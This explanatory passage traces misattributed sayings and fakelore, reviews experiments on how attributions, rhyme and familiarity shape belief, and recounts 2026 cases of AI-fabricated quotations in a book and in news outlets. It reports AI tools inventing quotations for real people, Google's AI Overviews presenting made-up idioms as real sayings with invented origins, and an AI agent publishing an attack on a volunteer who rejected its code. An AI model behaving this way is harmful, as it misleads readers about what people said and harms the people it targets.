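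Clark (1985), in *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle*, looked for other witnesses to the speech and judged Smith's version "Not proven." Clark worked at the US National Archives, which hold the official record of an 1855 treaty council where Seattle spoke. The record contains a few short statements in which Seattle calls the Americans friends and asks for medicine from a doctor he likes. Smith is not on the list of people present, and no one who was there is known to have mentioned a great oration. The record may be incomplete, since one settler accused the governor of suppressing another chief's speech of opposition.

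Later editors kept altering Chief Seattle's speech. Its best-known ending, "There is no death. Only a change of worlds," is missing from the 1887 text, and Clark suspects that John Rich added it in a 1932 pamphlet. In 1969 the classicist William Arrowsmith put the speech into modern English. He read his version to a large crowd on the first Earth Day, in 1970, and Perry was there, according to Kerr's *Oft-quoted "Speech" of Chief Seattle a Myth*.

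According to the web page *truth of chief seattle*, Perry asked Arrowsmith's permission to build on his version and described his own script as fiction. Perry changed the speech's content as well as its style. The older speech is about a defeated people and their dead. Phrase Finder's *Chief Seattle quote* reproduces a passage from it in which the chief asks, "How then can we become brothers?", whereas Perry's chief tells the white man that "Our God is also your God". Welch (2024), in *Interpretations of Chief siaʔɬs speech and character*, also finds that the film version added ecological language and changed Seattle's position on religion.

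Perry expected a credit as the writer. Abruzzi reports that the commission removed the words "written by" from the film's credits and attributed the speech to Seattle, and that Perry stopped working with it as a result. The true origin was lost at this point, and the people responsible knew who had written the script. The only explanation in the museum's account is that the producer wanted to show a distinguished chief delivering a statement of concern. He may have considered the change dramatic licence, but viewers had no way to know that.

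Perry bears some responsibility too. He could have invented a chief, but he used a real one, so viewers could tell only from the credit that the speech was fiction.

Copies soon circulated without the film. Clark describes how a Seattle newspaper traced one chain of copies in 1975. A wildlife magazine had taken the text from the magazine *Environmental Action*, which got it from the Seattle branch of Friends of the Earth. Members of that branch had seen it in the public library, but the library's staff knew nothing about it.

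By 1973 a version was in print as a letter from Seattle to President Franklin Pierce, dated 1855. Such a letter is much easier to test than a speech, because it would have passed through at least four government offices. Seattle could not write, and Clark reports that searches of the records of the Indian and Interior departments and of Pierce's papers found no trace of the letter.

Details in the text show that it was written later. Its speaker has seen "a thousand rotting buffaloes" that a white man shot from a passing train, but no buffalo lived around Puget Sound, and the transcontinental railroad was finished in 1869, three years after Seattle's death. Even so, Al Gore quoted the speech in a book in 1992, and *Brother Eagle, Sister Sky*, a children's book based on Perry's script, reached number five on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list. *Just Too Good to Be True*, a *Newsweek*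 article (Jones and Sawhill, 1992), reports that the children's book had sold 280,000 copies in about eight months and that Perry had tried repeatedly to correct the record. Kerr says that the myth kept growing after the *New York Times* told the true story that year.

### Fakelore and the people who get the credit

The American folklorist Richard Dorson used the word "fakelore" for "non-folklore hawked to the public as the real thing", as Lighter (2026) explains in *Major Antedating of "Fakelore"*, part of a mailing-list discussion of the word's history. Dorson usually gets the credit for coining the word around 1950, but Lighter found it, with a different meaning, in a North Carolina newspaper of 1944. One of Dorson's examples was Pecos Bill, a cowboy hero whom the writer Edward O'Reilly invented in 1923. As English Gratis notes in its entry on the word, a writer who draws on old stories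 or makes up a new one produces fakelore only by presenting the result as genuine tradition.

Abruzzi argues that inventions like the Seattle speech stereotype Native Americans even when they flatter them, because they ignore the diversity of these peoples. Susan Jeffers, who illustrated *Brother Eagle, Sister Sky*, consulted and drew the Lakota, who live on the Great Plains and have little to do with Puget Sound. When a reporter asked her about the text, she replied, "I don't know what he said," and added that Native Americans had lived by this philosophy. Perry told *Newsweek* that the speech he wrote had become another way of putting Native Americans on a pedestal while other people avoided responsibility for their own actions.

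An invented saying can also push a real one aside. Abruzzi thinks Seattle was talking about particular pieces of land, because he wanted his people to be able to keep visiting their burial grounds after the sale. Perry's chief considers all land sacred, a general sentiment that gives nobody a right to visit a grave. But Abruzzi's reading seems to depend partly on Smith's text, which he distrusts.

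Herman Viola, an expert on American Indian history at the Smithsonian Institution, saw little harm in the speech. He told *Newsweek* that it conveyed what many Indians had felt and that "some Indian out there" would have said that kind of thing. This is probably true, but it would be true of almost any sentiment and gives no reason to credit Seattle. Michael Her Many Horses, executive director of the Oglala Sioux tribe, had heard the speech on television. "It made me feel good, but it seemed too perfect," he told the magazine.

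A broader reply is that the idea of fakelore depends on a mistaken view of folklore. *In Defence of Fakelore* (Beach Combing, 2017) quotes the folklorist Francisco Vaz da Silva, who argues that folklore exists only through variation, and that variation comes from people's creative acts. If every storyteller changes the story, it is hard to say which version is authentic. Proverbs have individual makers too, as Mieder's examples from Schiller and Roosevelt show, and the makers' names are usually forgotten. On this view, an invented saying that people take up differs from traditional sayings only in age.

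The reply works well for "interesting times" if the tradition in question is English. People have repeated the sentence for ninety years, varied it and forgotten who made it up, which is how most proverbs begin. But Kennedy and the others called it a Chinese saying. It would become one only if Chinese speakers adopted it, and even then it would be a recent borrowing.

The harm to China is small but real. Readers are led to think the Chinese have a talent for elegant curses, when the maxim Chinese writers did use was a blunt statement that it is better to live in peace, even as a dog.

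"Desiderata" hardly counts as fakelore. Nobody is known to have deliberately passed it off as older than it is, and it isn't falsely attributed to a whole people. The misattribution harmed its author, Ehrmann. The poem has become a tradition of its own through recital at many weddings and funerals, and an American court has ruled that it is in the public domain. None of that required a false date, and Kates's anthology had offered his readers the same comfort with Ehrmann named as the author.

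The best evidence for the reply in Seattle's case is that Native readers have taken up the older speech. In February 1994 an Oregon newspaper's page of Native community news printed it as *Chief Seattle's Oration* (1994) and noted that Native publications had often quoted parts of it. If a community makes a text its own, an outsider who objects that Smith, a Victorian doctor, wrote it has missed something. However, the newspaper introduced the speech as "the same words he used in 1854", so its readers were accepting it as history rather than adopting a text they knew to be Smith's.

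Clark goes further and argues that "noble thoughts based on a lie lose their nobility". That is too strong, because a warning about pollution is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. His stronger point is that the speech is useless as supporting evidence. People quoted Perry's script to show what Native Americans believed in 1854, and a text from 1972 can't show that, however many people now love it. The University of Washington includes the script in a collection of texts by and about Native people, listed as Perry (1972), in *Chief Seattle's Speech*, with the film named as its source.

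## What an attribution does to a reader's belief

Greg Abbott told reporters that it was irrelevant who had made the remark about fascists. Psychologists can test that claim by giving two groups the same sentence, telling only one group that Churchill said it, and comparing how much each group agrees with it. If the name is irrelevant, the two groups' average ratings should match.

A false attribution can harm a reader in two ways. It can give them a false belief about history, for example that Churchill warned people about anti-fascists, and it can give them undeserved confidence in the saying itself. A reader who accepts the attribution has the false belief whatever they think of the saying, but they gain undeserved confidence only if the name changes how they judge it.

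A true attribution can justify some extra confidence. Suppose a reader thinks an unsigned piece of advice is as likely to be sound as not, and that sound advice is twice as likely as unsound advice to come with the name of an author she trusts. Bayes's rule then gives:

odds of sound advice, given the name = odds without the name × P(name | sound) / P(name | unsound)

With these made-up numbers, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so her confidence rises from 50% to 67%. But if somebody invented the attribution, the name is no evidence about the advice, and the extra 17 points are unwarranted even though she reasoned correctly. The same applies to "as the old proverb says". The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* suggests that people may trust familiar sayings because they assume a saying must have lasted for a reason. That assumption is sensible for a real proverb, but not for one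 a chatbot has just invented.

### Agreement with sayings from one's own side

In 1936 the American psychologist Irving Lorge asked people how far they agreed with political statements attributed to different people. They tended to agree more when they thought more highly of the supposed author. Solomon Asch replied in *The Psychological Review* (1948) that the name changes what readers take the sentence to mean. One of the statements was Thomas Jefferson's remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing. Readers may imagine healthy political agitation if they think Jefferson said it, and a revolution if they think Lenin did. If Asch was right, the two groups are judging different claims, and their answers could differ even if neither group gives the statement extra credit because of its author.

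Short sayings that nearly everybody accepts leave less room for reinterpretation. In *The source attribution effect* (2018), Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues used such sayings in four studies with 2,182 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. In the second study, they gave 20 sayings to German-speaking atheists recruited through a Facebook group and to Christians recruited at church services and other gatherings. Twelve were Old Testament verses, and the researchers expected most people to agree with eight of them and disagree with four. The other eight sayings came from Greek philosophers. Some participants saw no source, while the others saw all 20 labelled as Bible verses, which was false for the philosophers' sayings.

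The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Sayings | Atheists, no source | Atheists, Bible label | Christians, no source | Christians, Bible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verses most people accept | 4.85 | 4.47 | 5.36 | 5.74 |
| Verses most people reject | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| Greek philosophers' sayings | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.90 | 4.41 |

For the verses most people accept, the label lowered the atheists' agreement by 0.38 points and raised the Christians' by the same amount. The false label on the philosophers' sayings raised the Christians' agreement by about half a point. Hanel and colleagues conclude that the real origin of a saying did not matter. That fits the Christians' ratings, but the label lowered the atheists' agreement only for genuine verses.

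Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

d = (average with the label − average without it) / standard deviation

The false label increased Christians' agreement with the philosophers' sayings, with a d of 0.64. Roughly 74% of the Christians who saw the label agreed more than the average Christian who saw no source. This is a fairly large effect for social psychology, but the content of the sayings mattered far more. Both groups rated the acceptable verses about three points above the unacceptable ones (d > 2). One of the unacceptable verses demands a man's life because he let another man live, and calling such verses scripture made no reliable difference to how Christians rated them.

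The fourth study tested what were in effect fabricated quotations. Hanel and colleagues adapted ten statements from a questionnaire about values, such as "It is better to be loyal to our friends," and credited them to Theresa May or Jeremy Corbyn, who then led the Conservative and Labour parties. Labour supporters agreed more with the statements when they carried Corbyn's name than when they were unsigned, and Conservative supporters agreed less. May's name caused no such split. Whichever name they carried, all ten statements still averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so the invented attributions changed how strongly people agreed but did not turn agreement into disagreement on average.

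A false attribution can also create undeserved doubt. An atheist may discount a sensible sentence because someone has attributed it to Ecclesiastes, and a Conservative may discount a truism because it seems to come from Corbyn.

In the third study, run in the week before the 2016 US election, researchers showed 623 Americans quotations from politicians of both parties. Some participants saw the right names, some saw names from the rival party and some saw none. Democrats and Republicans both favoured quotations that seemed to come from their own side. Half the participants were told to think carefully about each statement and half to answer quickly, but this made no consistent difference. Education didn't reduce the effect either, although in the first study the less educated atheists had reacted more strongly to religious labels.

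Names can have a much larger effect on how people judge an action. Hanel and colleagues describe a 1966 study in which Jewish pupils read the Old Testament account of Joshua capturing a city and killing everyone in it. Sixty per cent approved, compared with 7% when the same passage was about a General Lin in ancient China. Asch's explanation fits here, because replacing Joshua with an unknown general also changes what the story is about. Changing the author of a proverb about patience changes its meaning much less.

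### Imitations credited to famous poets

In *A rose by any other name*, Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues (2012) tested how readers judge a pastiche presented under the name of the author it imitates. They chose eight short poems by four of Israel's most celebrated poets, avoiding their best-known work, and wrote an imitation of each in little more than 10 or 15 minutes. Then 281 students rated real or imitation poems from 0 to 100, with either the famous poet's name or an invented one attached.

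A famous name raised the average rating from 70 to 76 (d of about 0.45). The real poems and the imitations both averaged 73. The imitations averaged about 69 under invented names and just over 75 under famous ones. In a second experiment, 245 other students saw a real poem beside its imitation and had to pick the real one. They were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, though their average confidence was 67%.

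Bar-Hillel and colleagues tested whether the students had only pretended to like the famous poets more, so as to seem cultivated. They used a poem by Yehuda Amichai, which readers rated 54 without his name and 63 with it. Another group rated the poem 47 unsigned, then learned who wrote it and guessed the average rating from people who had known all along. They guessed 80, so they expected the name to add about 33 points, when it really added about nine. Readers who were deliberately adding points for the name should have known roughly how many they would add. The researchers conclude that the poem really does seem better to people who know its author, and that they don't notice the name's influence.

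People who had not read the poem guessed that Amichai's name would add 30 points. People know that famous names impress readers but seem to overestimate the effect, so intuition is a poor guide to how much an attribution matters.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues also looked for the change of meaning that Asch described. They asked readers to rate the Amichai poem on 24 scales, such as personal to general and refined to coarse. The average ratings with and without his name had a correlation of 0.93, so the two groups described the poem in almost the same way. On nearly every scale, the name moved the ratings slightly towards the qualities people associate with good poetry, but only the difference on the scale from rich to poor remained statistically significant after a strict correction for making 24 comparisons. The name made the poem seem better without changing much about how readers described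 it, which counts against Asch's account for the poem. A political remark about rebellion, however, leaves much more open to interpretation.

Rating a line's literary quality is different from believing the line is true. A reader could admire a line more because Marcus Aurelius supposedly wrote it and still ignore its advice.

### When a famous name makes no difference

In *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) found no clear sign that famous names make quotations more appealing, though they had expected this effect. They took 60 little-known quotations about love, friendship, money, success, science and literature from a website, and attached either famous names, such as Einstein's, or randomly generated ones. In the first experiment, 161 people chose the more inspirational of two quotations on each topic, and the famous names gave no significant advantage. People were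 more likely to choose quotations that had been chosen often in an earlier test without names.

In a later experiment, 190 people rated the same quotations, one on each topic, under famous or unknown names. Quotations under famous names got slightly higher ratings, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Telling people that a quotation was popular had more effect. People chose quotations described as popular more often when picking between two, and gave them significantly higher ratings on two of the six topics when rating them singly.

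These experiments could have missed a small effect of names. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they judged which quotations were inspirational or good, not which were true. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a famous name does much to improve people's opinion of a saying they can judge for themselves.

The experiments also complicate O'Toole and Shapiro's view that a famous name helps a saying spread. Acerbi and Tehrani suggest that a saying may spread first, because people like it, and pick up the famous name along the way. People remember the words better than the speaker, so when they repeat the saying they guess at a name they know. Einstein is wrongly credited with more sayings than Niels Bohr because more people have heard of Einstein. This could explain much of why sayings drift towards famous people, even if people have no preference for famous names. But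 the experiments measured which quotations people liked, not which they would pass on, and someone might share the Twain version of a joke because it makes a better story.

Names may matter more when a sentence gives the reader little to judge. Gligorić and Vilotijević, in *Who said it?* (2020), compared meaningful quotations with grammatical but meaningless sentences made of impressive words. A famous author's name made the meaningless sentences seem more profound, but its effect on the meaningful ones was inconsistent. Ross, McKay and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the statements more credible when they were credited to the scientist, which the researchers call "the Einstein effect". In an undergraduate thesis, however, Brogden (2020) found that naming a source had no direct effect on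 how profound meaningless sentences seemed.

Many sayings fall between these extremes. "A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor" has a meaning, but the reader must work out what the lamp and the floor stand for. If a name adds most to a reader's belief when the meaning is unclear, then an attribution to Marcus Aurelius would add more to belief in the lamp sentence than in "save some money every month".

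### Rhyme, familiarity and sounding deep

The wording of a saying can also make people more confident in it than they should be, even without an attribution. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh took 30 rhyming aphorisms that their participants did not know and made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour than the versions without rhyme, although both made nearly the same claim. The difference shrank when the researchers warned participants to judge the claim and not the poetry.

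McGlone and Tofighbakhsh propose that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Synonyms never match perfectly, so a slight change in meaning or rhythm may account for some of the difference, but that could hardly explain why a warning about poetry helped.

Familiarity has a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) report that American students rated the well-known saying that opposites attract as more accurate than a new sentence making the same claim, "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another". The saying kept its reputation despite contradictory research and the equally familiar proverb that birds of a feather flock together. But the new sentence is also longer and duller, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

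A sentence can seem deep without making a claim. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that randomly assemble impressive words into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their third study, 114 people rated the profundity of these sentences, some vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain facts. None of them had an author's name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plain facts averaged 1.44, the random sentences and tweets 2.72, and the motivational quotations 3.05.

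The motivational quotations were rated only a third of a point higher than the random sentences and tweets. People who did better on a test of common reasoning errors gave the empty sentences lower ratings but rated the motivational quotations about the same as everyone else did. They seem to have responded to a lack of meaning rather than to a grand style, which would not help them with a new saying that makes sense but gives bad advice.

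A language model that has learned the patterns of old proverbs can invent sayings with the same kind of rhyme, balance and vague imagery. Such a saying may seem truer than a plain sentence making the same point, even after a false attribution is removed.

### Repetition and forgotten sources

People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is again that the statement is easier to process. Sutton (2023), in *rhyme as reason effect in psychology*, quotes McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's comparison of rhyme with repetition on this ground. An invented saying may therefore gain credibility as people copy it, even if none of them has a new reason to believe it. This could begin on first reading if the saying borrows a familiar frame, as the Slovene splices from ChatGPT-4o did, though that is a guess.

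People can remember a saying without connecting it to its source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles that they credited to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but about a month later the difference had disappeared. They proposed that people still remembered what they had read but stopped connecting it with its source. Psychologists call the delayed increase in a distrusted source's influence the sleeper effect.

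If the same happens with sayings, a false attribution should do less harm over time, as readers forget the name that gave the saying authority. But readers can also forget a warning. Someone who learns today that a chatbot made up a proverb may remember only the proverb next month, and by then it will sound familiar. Articles on public affairs are much longer than proverbs and contain arguments, so the pattern may not hold exactly for sayings.

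### Sayings written by language models

In most of these experiments, the researchers assumed, without checking, that participants believed the false attributions. Acerbi and Tehrani chose little-known quotations so that a wrong name would not contradict what participants already knew. Afterwards they told everyone that some of the names were false and gave them a link to the real sources. Hanel and colleagues did ask their British participants how convinced they were that May or Corbyn had said the lines. In one of the two sets of statements, the names had the most influence on the participants who were most convinced, but the other set showed no such pattern.

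The false belief is the more certain of the two harms, because a reader can be wrong about what Churchill said without being impressed by him. There is some evidence for undeserved confidence, but it is mixed. When a name did raise people's ratings of meaningful sayings or poems, the effect was usually between about a third and two thirds of a standard deviation, and Acerbi and Tehrani could not detect one. A higher rating also may not affect decisions, since someone can agree half a point more with a line about moderation without becoming more moderate.

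*Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a study in which 672 people rated meaningless statements from an AI generator. People with higher IQs tended to rate the statements as less profound, with a correlation of −0.28. These statements were meaningless, but current models can write sayings that make sense and that readers could easily mistake for proverbs.

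None of the experiments described here tested such sayings. A direct test would give different readers the lamp sentence with no source, as an old proverb, under Marcus Aurelius's name, or with a note that a model had just written it. The note might also affect ratings because people may have views about AI-written text in general. The researchers would need to ask each reader both where the sentence came from and whether it was good advice, because a reader could be right about only one of these. They should ask both questions again a month later, when some readers will remember the sentence but have forgotten the note.

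## Quotations that AI tools invented for real people

The participants in those experiments had little reason to doubt the names they saw. Editors and reporters check names and wording as part of their job, yet in 2026 a book publisher and several news organisations published quotations that AI tools had invented.

### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the Sustainable Media Center, a New York nonprofit, spent about four years on *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. It came out on 12 May 2026 with a foreword by Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Rosenbaum already knew that chatbots invent quotations. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* (Lasica, 2026), an interview from the day of publication, describes how Rosenbaum would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotations and get some that were not in it.

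On Sunday 17 May, Ben Mullin of the *New York Times* telephoned Rosenbaum, who wrote *The Future of Truth*. According to Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Mullin had emailed to ask for the source of a quotation that the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By Monday night Rosenbaum had admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". On 19 May the newspaper published *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, which reports more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. Its reporters had reviewed only parts of the book.

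Some of the quotations were wholly invented. The book quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror that is "polished and articulate, but ultimately empty behind the surface". Swisher told the newspaper that she "never said that", and joked that ChatGPT had made her sound uptight. The book also attributes two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who replied that neither is in her book and that both are wrong. One would mislead readers about her science, because it has her say that young people integrate "emotional and social signals". In her view there are no such signals, only signals that the brain interprets as emotional or social.

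Another quotation mixed real words with false ones. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, described efforts to undermine truth as "a form of ideological supremacy". The book adds a clause to the quotation about displacing truth "as a societal value". McIntyre said that, to his knowledge, he had never used that phrase.

The book quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, accurately but gives the wrong source. It cites her *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she said the sentence in a 2023 radio interview. This is a milder error than crediting Twain with somebody else's joke, because the book names the person who said it.

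### How the errors got past the editors

The newspaper identified the false quotations by asking the people named. The account of how they got into the book comes mainly from Rosenbaum himself. He says he wrote the book and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 quotations that failed a check. In November, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026) put the number of fabricated quotations at about 20 and said that some 30 people who worked on the book had missed them. The two figures may count different things, since a quotation can fail a check without being fabricated, as Broussard's did.

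Rosenbaum says some of the errors arose during editing, when the AI "fixed" quotations already in the text. This fits the McIntyre quotation well, because a tool told to improve a paragraph could easily have extended a real phrase. It doesn't explain the Broussard quotation, whose wording is intact. Swisher's could have arisen during either research or editing, and comparing the drafts would show which. If an early draft contains a real remark of hers, the AI probably rewrote it later. If the mirror is already there, the error dates from the research, and ChatGPT may have supplied it in the way Rosenbaum described to Lasica.

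He also explains why the editors missed the false quotations. Early AI errors were easy to spot, he writes, because they came with dead links, false reference numbers or no source at all. The editors caught those but missed some of the errors that "read cleanly".

Some arithmetic supports him. If each round independently catches a share c of the false quotations that reach it, the share that survives five rounds is:

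P(survives five rounds) = (1 − c)⁵

If c is one half, only about 3% of false quotations survive, so the manuscript would have had to start with about 830 for 26 to get through. But Rosenbaum says the whole book has just over 400 citations. If c is one tenth, 59% survive, and starting with 44 is enough. So either most rounds included little checking of quotations against their sources, or some of the false quotations were introduced late and went through fewer rounds, which would have happened if an AI tool altered them during editing.

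Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments. The disclosure was honest, but it did not help readers tell the words invented for Swisher from the many accurate quotations around them. He has since paid for a page-by-page check and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed a correct quotation with Swisher. In his essay about the affair, he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the answer with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The chatbot did produce those words, but they are not evidence of the company's position.

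### Ars Technica and Mediahuis

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica reported that an AI agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular plotting software, after he rejected its code. The article quoted him as predicting on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that the blog contains no such sentence. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Shambaugh said so publicly and added that Ars Technica had never contacted him. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* says that Ars Technica's readers also noticed that the quotations were missing from the blog the article linked to.

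Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, according to 404 Media, or two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In its *Editor’s Note* (2026), Ars Technica confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards".

There are two explanations of how it happened. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took full responsibility. He said that he was working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he took for Shambaugh's own words. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* includes his statement and reports that the site dismissed him. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's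 code change request* describes Shambaugh's guess. His blog blocks AI tools, so he suspected that the tool could not open the page and made something up, whereas in Edwards's account the AI altered real words. Either way, opening the blog and searching for the sentence would have exposed the error.

The site already required writers to label AI-generated material. Edwards broke this rule without realising, because he thought the words were Shambaugh's. Such a rule depends on writers knowing which words AI generated.

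In the third case, Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, doubted some quotations in a newsletter about a journalism project at Columbia University. The newsletter was by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who had until recently run the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. Vandermeersch had quoted eight people, and van den Bos could not find their words anywhere. One of the eight wrote *Did I Really Say That?* (CJR, 2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. NRC then investigated its former editor. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the newspaper found dozens of fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 articles, and that seven people confirmed they had never made the statements.

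Vandermeersch apologised, and Mediahuis suspended him from his post as a fellow in journalism and society. The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* quotes his explanation that he had relied on AI summaries of reports, "trusting they were accurate". He added that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR article rejects the idea that they were paraphrases, because a paraphrase needs an original. Its author searched for any remark about "immersive knowledge", the subject of the invented quotation, and found none. Google's AI summaries pointed to a speech by somebody else that quoted the author on a different matter.

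All three men knew about the problem beforehand. Rosenbaum had described it to an interviewer, Edwards reported on AI for a living, and Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues about it. According to Desmarais, Vandermeersch had learned the year before that two of his own articles contained AI-generated quotations, and had not corrected them. He wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes". Knowing in general that chatbots make things up seems to offer little protection when a particular sentence looks right. That is a reason to think a note beside the sentence would do more good than a standing warning.

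### Which check catches which error

A checker can ask the person quoted, search for the words anywhere, or compare the quotation with the source the writer cites. The table shows how each check would have handled the errors in Rosenbaum's book.

| Error | Example | Ask the person | Search for the words anywhere | Compare with the cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | Swisher, Barrett | Catches it | Finds nothing, which is suspicious but proves little | Catches it |
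| Real words altered | McIntyre | Catches it if the person remembers the exact wording | May find the genuine half and mislead the checker | Catches it if the checker reads to the end of the quotation |
| Real words, wrong source | Broussard | May miss it, because the person did say the words | Can find the true source | Catches it |

Only comparing the quotation with the cited source catches all three. Harbinger relays similar advice from Rosenbaum, who recommends opening every link an AI tool supplies and confirming that the exact words are on the page. Checking only that the link works, or that the book exists, would have caught none of the errors in the table. *How Emotions Are Made* and *Artificial Unintelligence* are both real books by the people named.

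The comparison also takes little time. If each of 400 citations took ten minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole book would take about 67 hours, which is not much for a four-year project. *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*, from Miller's Book Review, calls this kind of checking "basic hygiene" and observes that authors misquote people every day without help from a language model. The long history of false Churchill and Lincoln quotations supports this. These cases therefore can't show that AI has made misquotation more common, but they do show that a writer can now ask a tool for a real quotation and get a false one.

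Steve Fuller, who wrote a book on post-truth, is more relaxed about such errors. In MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), a column by Rosenbaum, he suggests that AI's mixing of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". McIntyre's case comes closest to supporting him. McIntyre told The New York Times that the ideas in the quotations were "concordant with my work", and that the disputed phrase would probably have been acceptable without quotation marks. But readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are McIntyre's, and some of them were not. Fuller's suggestion fails for Barrett, who rejects both the ideas and the wording.

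### When nobody can object

In all three cases, living people settled whether the quotations were real. Swisher could say that the sentence about the mirror was not hers, which a search that found nothing could not have shown. Such denials are strong evidence, but memory is fallible, and McIntyre added "to my knowledge". Sometimes people other than those quoted noticed the problem first. Mullin's questions began with a quotation from an unnamed researcher, and van den Bos became suspicious before he contacted anyone at Columbia.

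These cases also include only the errors that came to light, so they don't show how many invented quotations are in print. A false quotation is more likely to be exposed when the person is alive, famous and easy to reach, and when the words clash with that person's real views. One that McIntyre found agreeable might have gone uncorrected for years if a reporter had not asked him about it.

More invented quotations appeared during the year. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes kept by the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, reports that the *New York Times* itself printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Poilievre, like Swisher, could object to the quotation himself.

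In other cases the speaker did not exist. In June 2026 Techdirt carried an article about a website called News-USA Today, which in two months had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None of the five is a real person, but the foundation could complain because it knows who works there. In September, Waugh (2026) reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that a psychology expert quoted by several publications was also AI-generated. Asking the expert to confirm the quotations would have been useless, and it would have been misleading if whoever ran the persona had confirmed them.

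Invented sayings are often harder to catch than any of these, because the supposed speaker may be dead and unable to deny them. If a model credits the lamp sentence to Marcus Aurelius, somebody has to think of checking the *Meditations*.

Opening the cited source is the one check that catches all three errors in Rosenbaum's book, but an editor can't do that for a line introduced with "as the old proverb says", because no source is cited. The best substitute is to search a dictionary of proverbs or a large archive. But an editor with a deadline is unlikely to search as thoroughly as Meterc and Mrvič did for the Slovene proverbs, particularly for one line in an essay that sounds right and offends nobody.

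## How models answer when asked about a saying

An editor who has no time to search an archive can ask a chatbot whether a proverb is real or who said a line. But the same kind of tool may have invented the saying, and the chatbot can mislead the editor by confirming a proverb that nobody uses or naming the wrong author.

### Made-up idioms explained as real

In April 2025, people found that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning" and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Tangermann, in *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*, reports that the Overview called this an idiom warning that you can't deceive the same person twice. Zwicky (2025), in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes a *WIRED* writer who found that the feature would confirm that "your gibberish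 is a real saying" and explain where it came from.

The interpretations were often reasonable. "Lick" can mean "defeat", and a badger that had lost one fight might well be harder to beat in the next. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and tried it. The Overview's explanation was that someone harmless and well-intentioned still can't stop a disaster. A newly invented sentence can still have a meaning, as the lamp sentence shows.

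But calling the phrase an "idiom" also claims that English speakers already use it and understand it this way. Some answers went further and gave an origin. When asked about "peanut butter platform heels", the Overview said the phrase referred to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to make diamonds.

Tangermann also reproduces two explanations of "the bicycle eats first". One is that cyclists should eat enough carbohydrates, and the other is that learners should master balance before anything else. People who use a real idiom mostly agree on what it means, so asking a model about a phrase in two separate conversations is an easy way to test whether the phrase is real. This would not catch every invention, since a model may well give the same sensible reading of the badger sentence each time.

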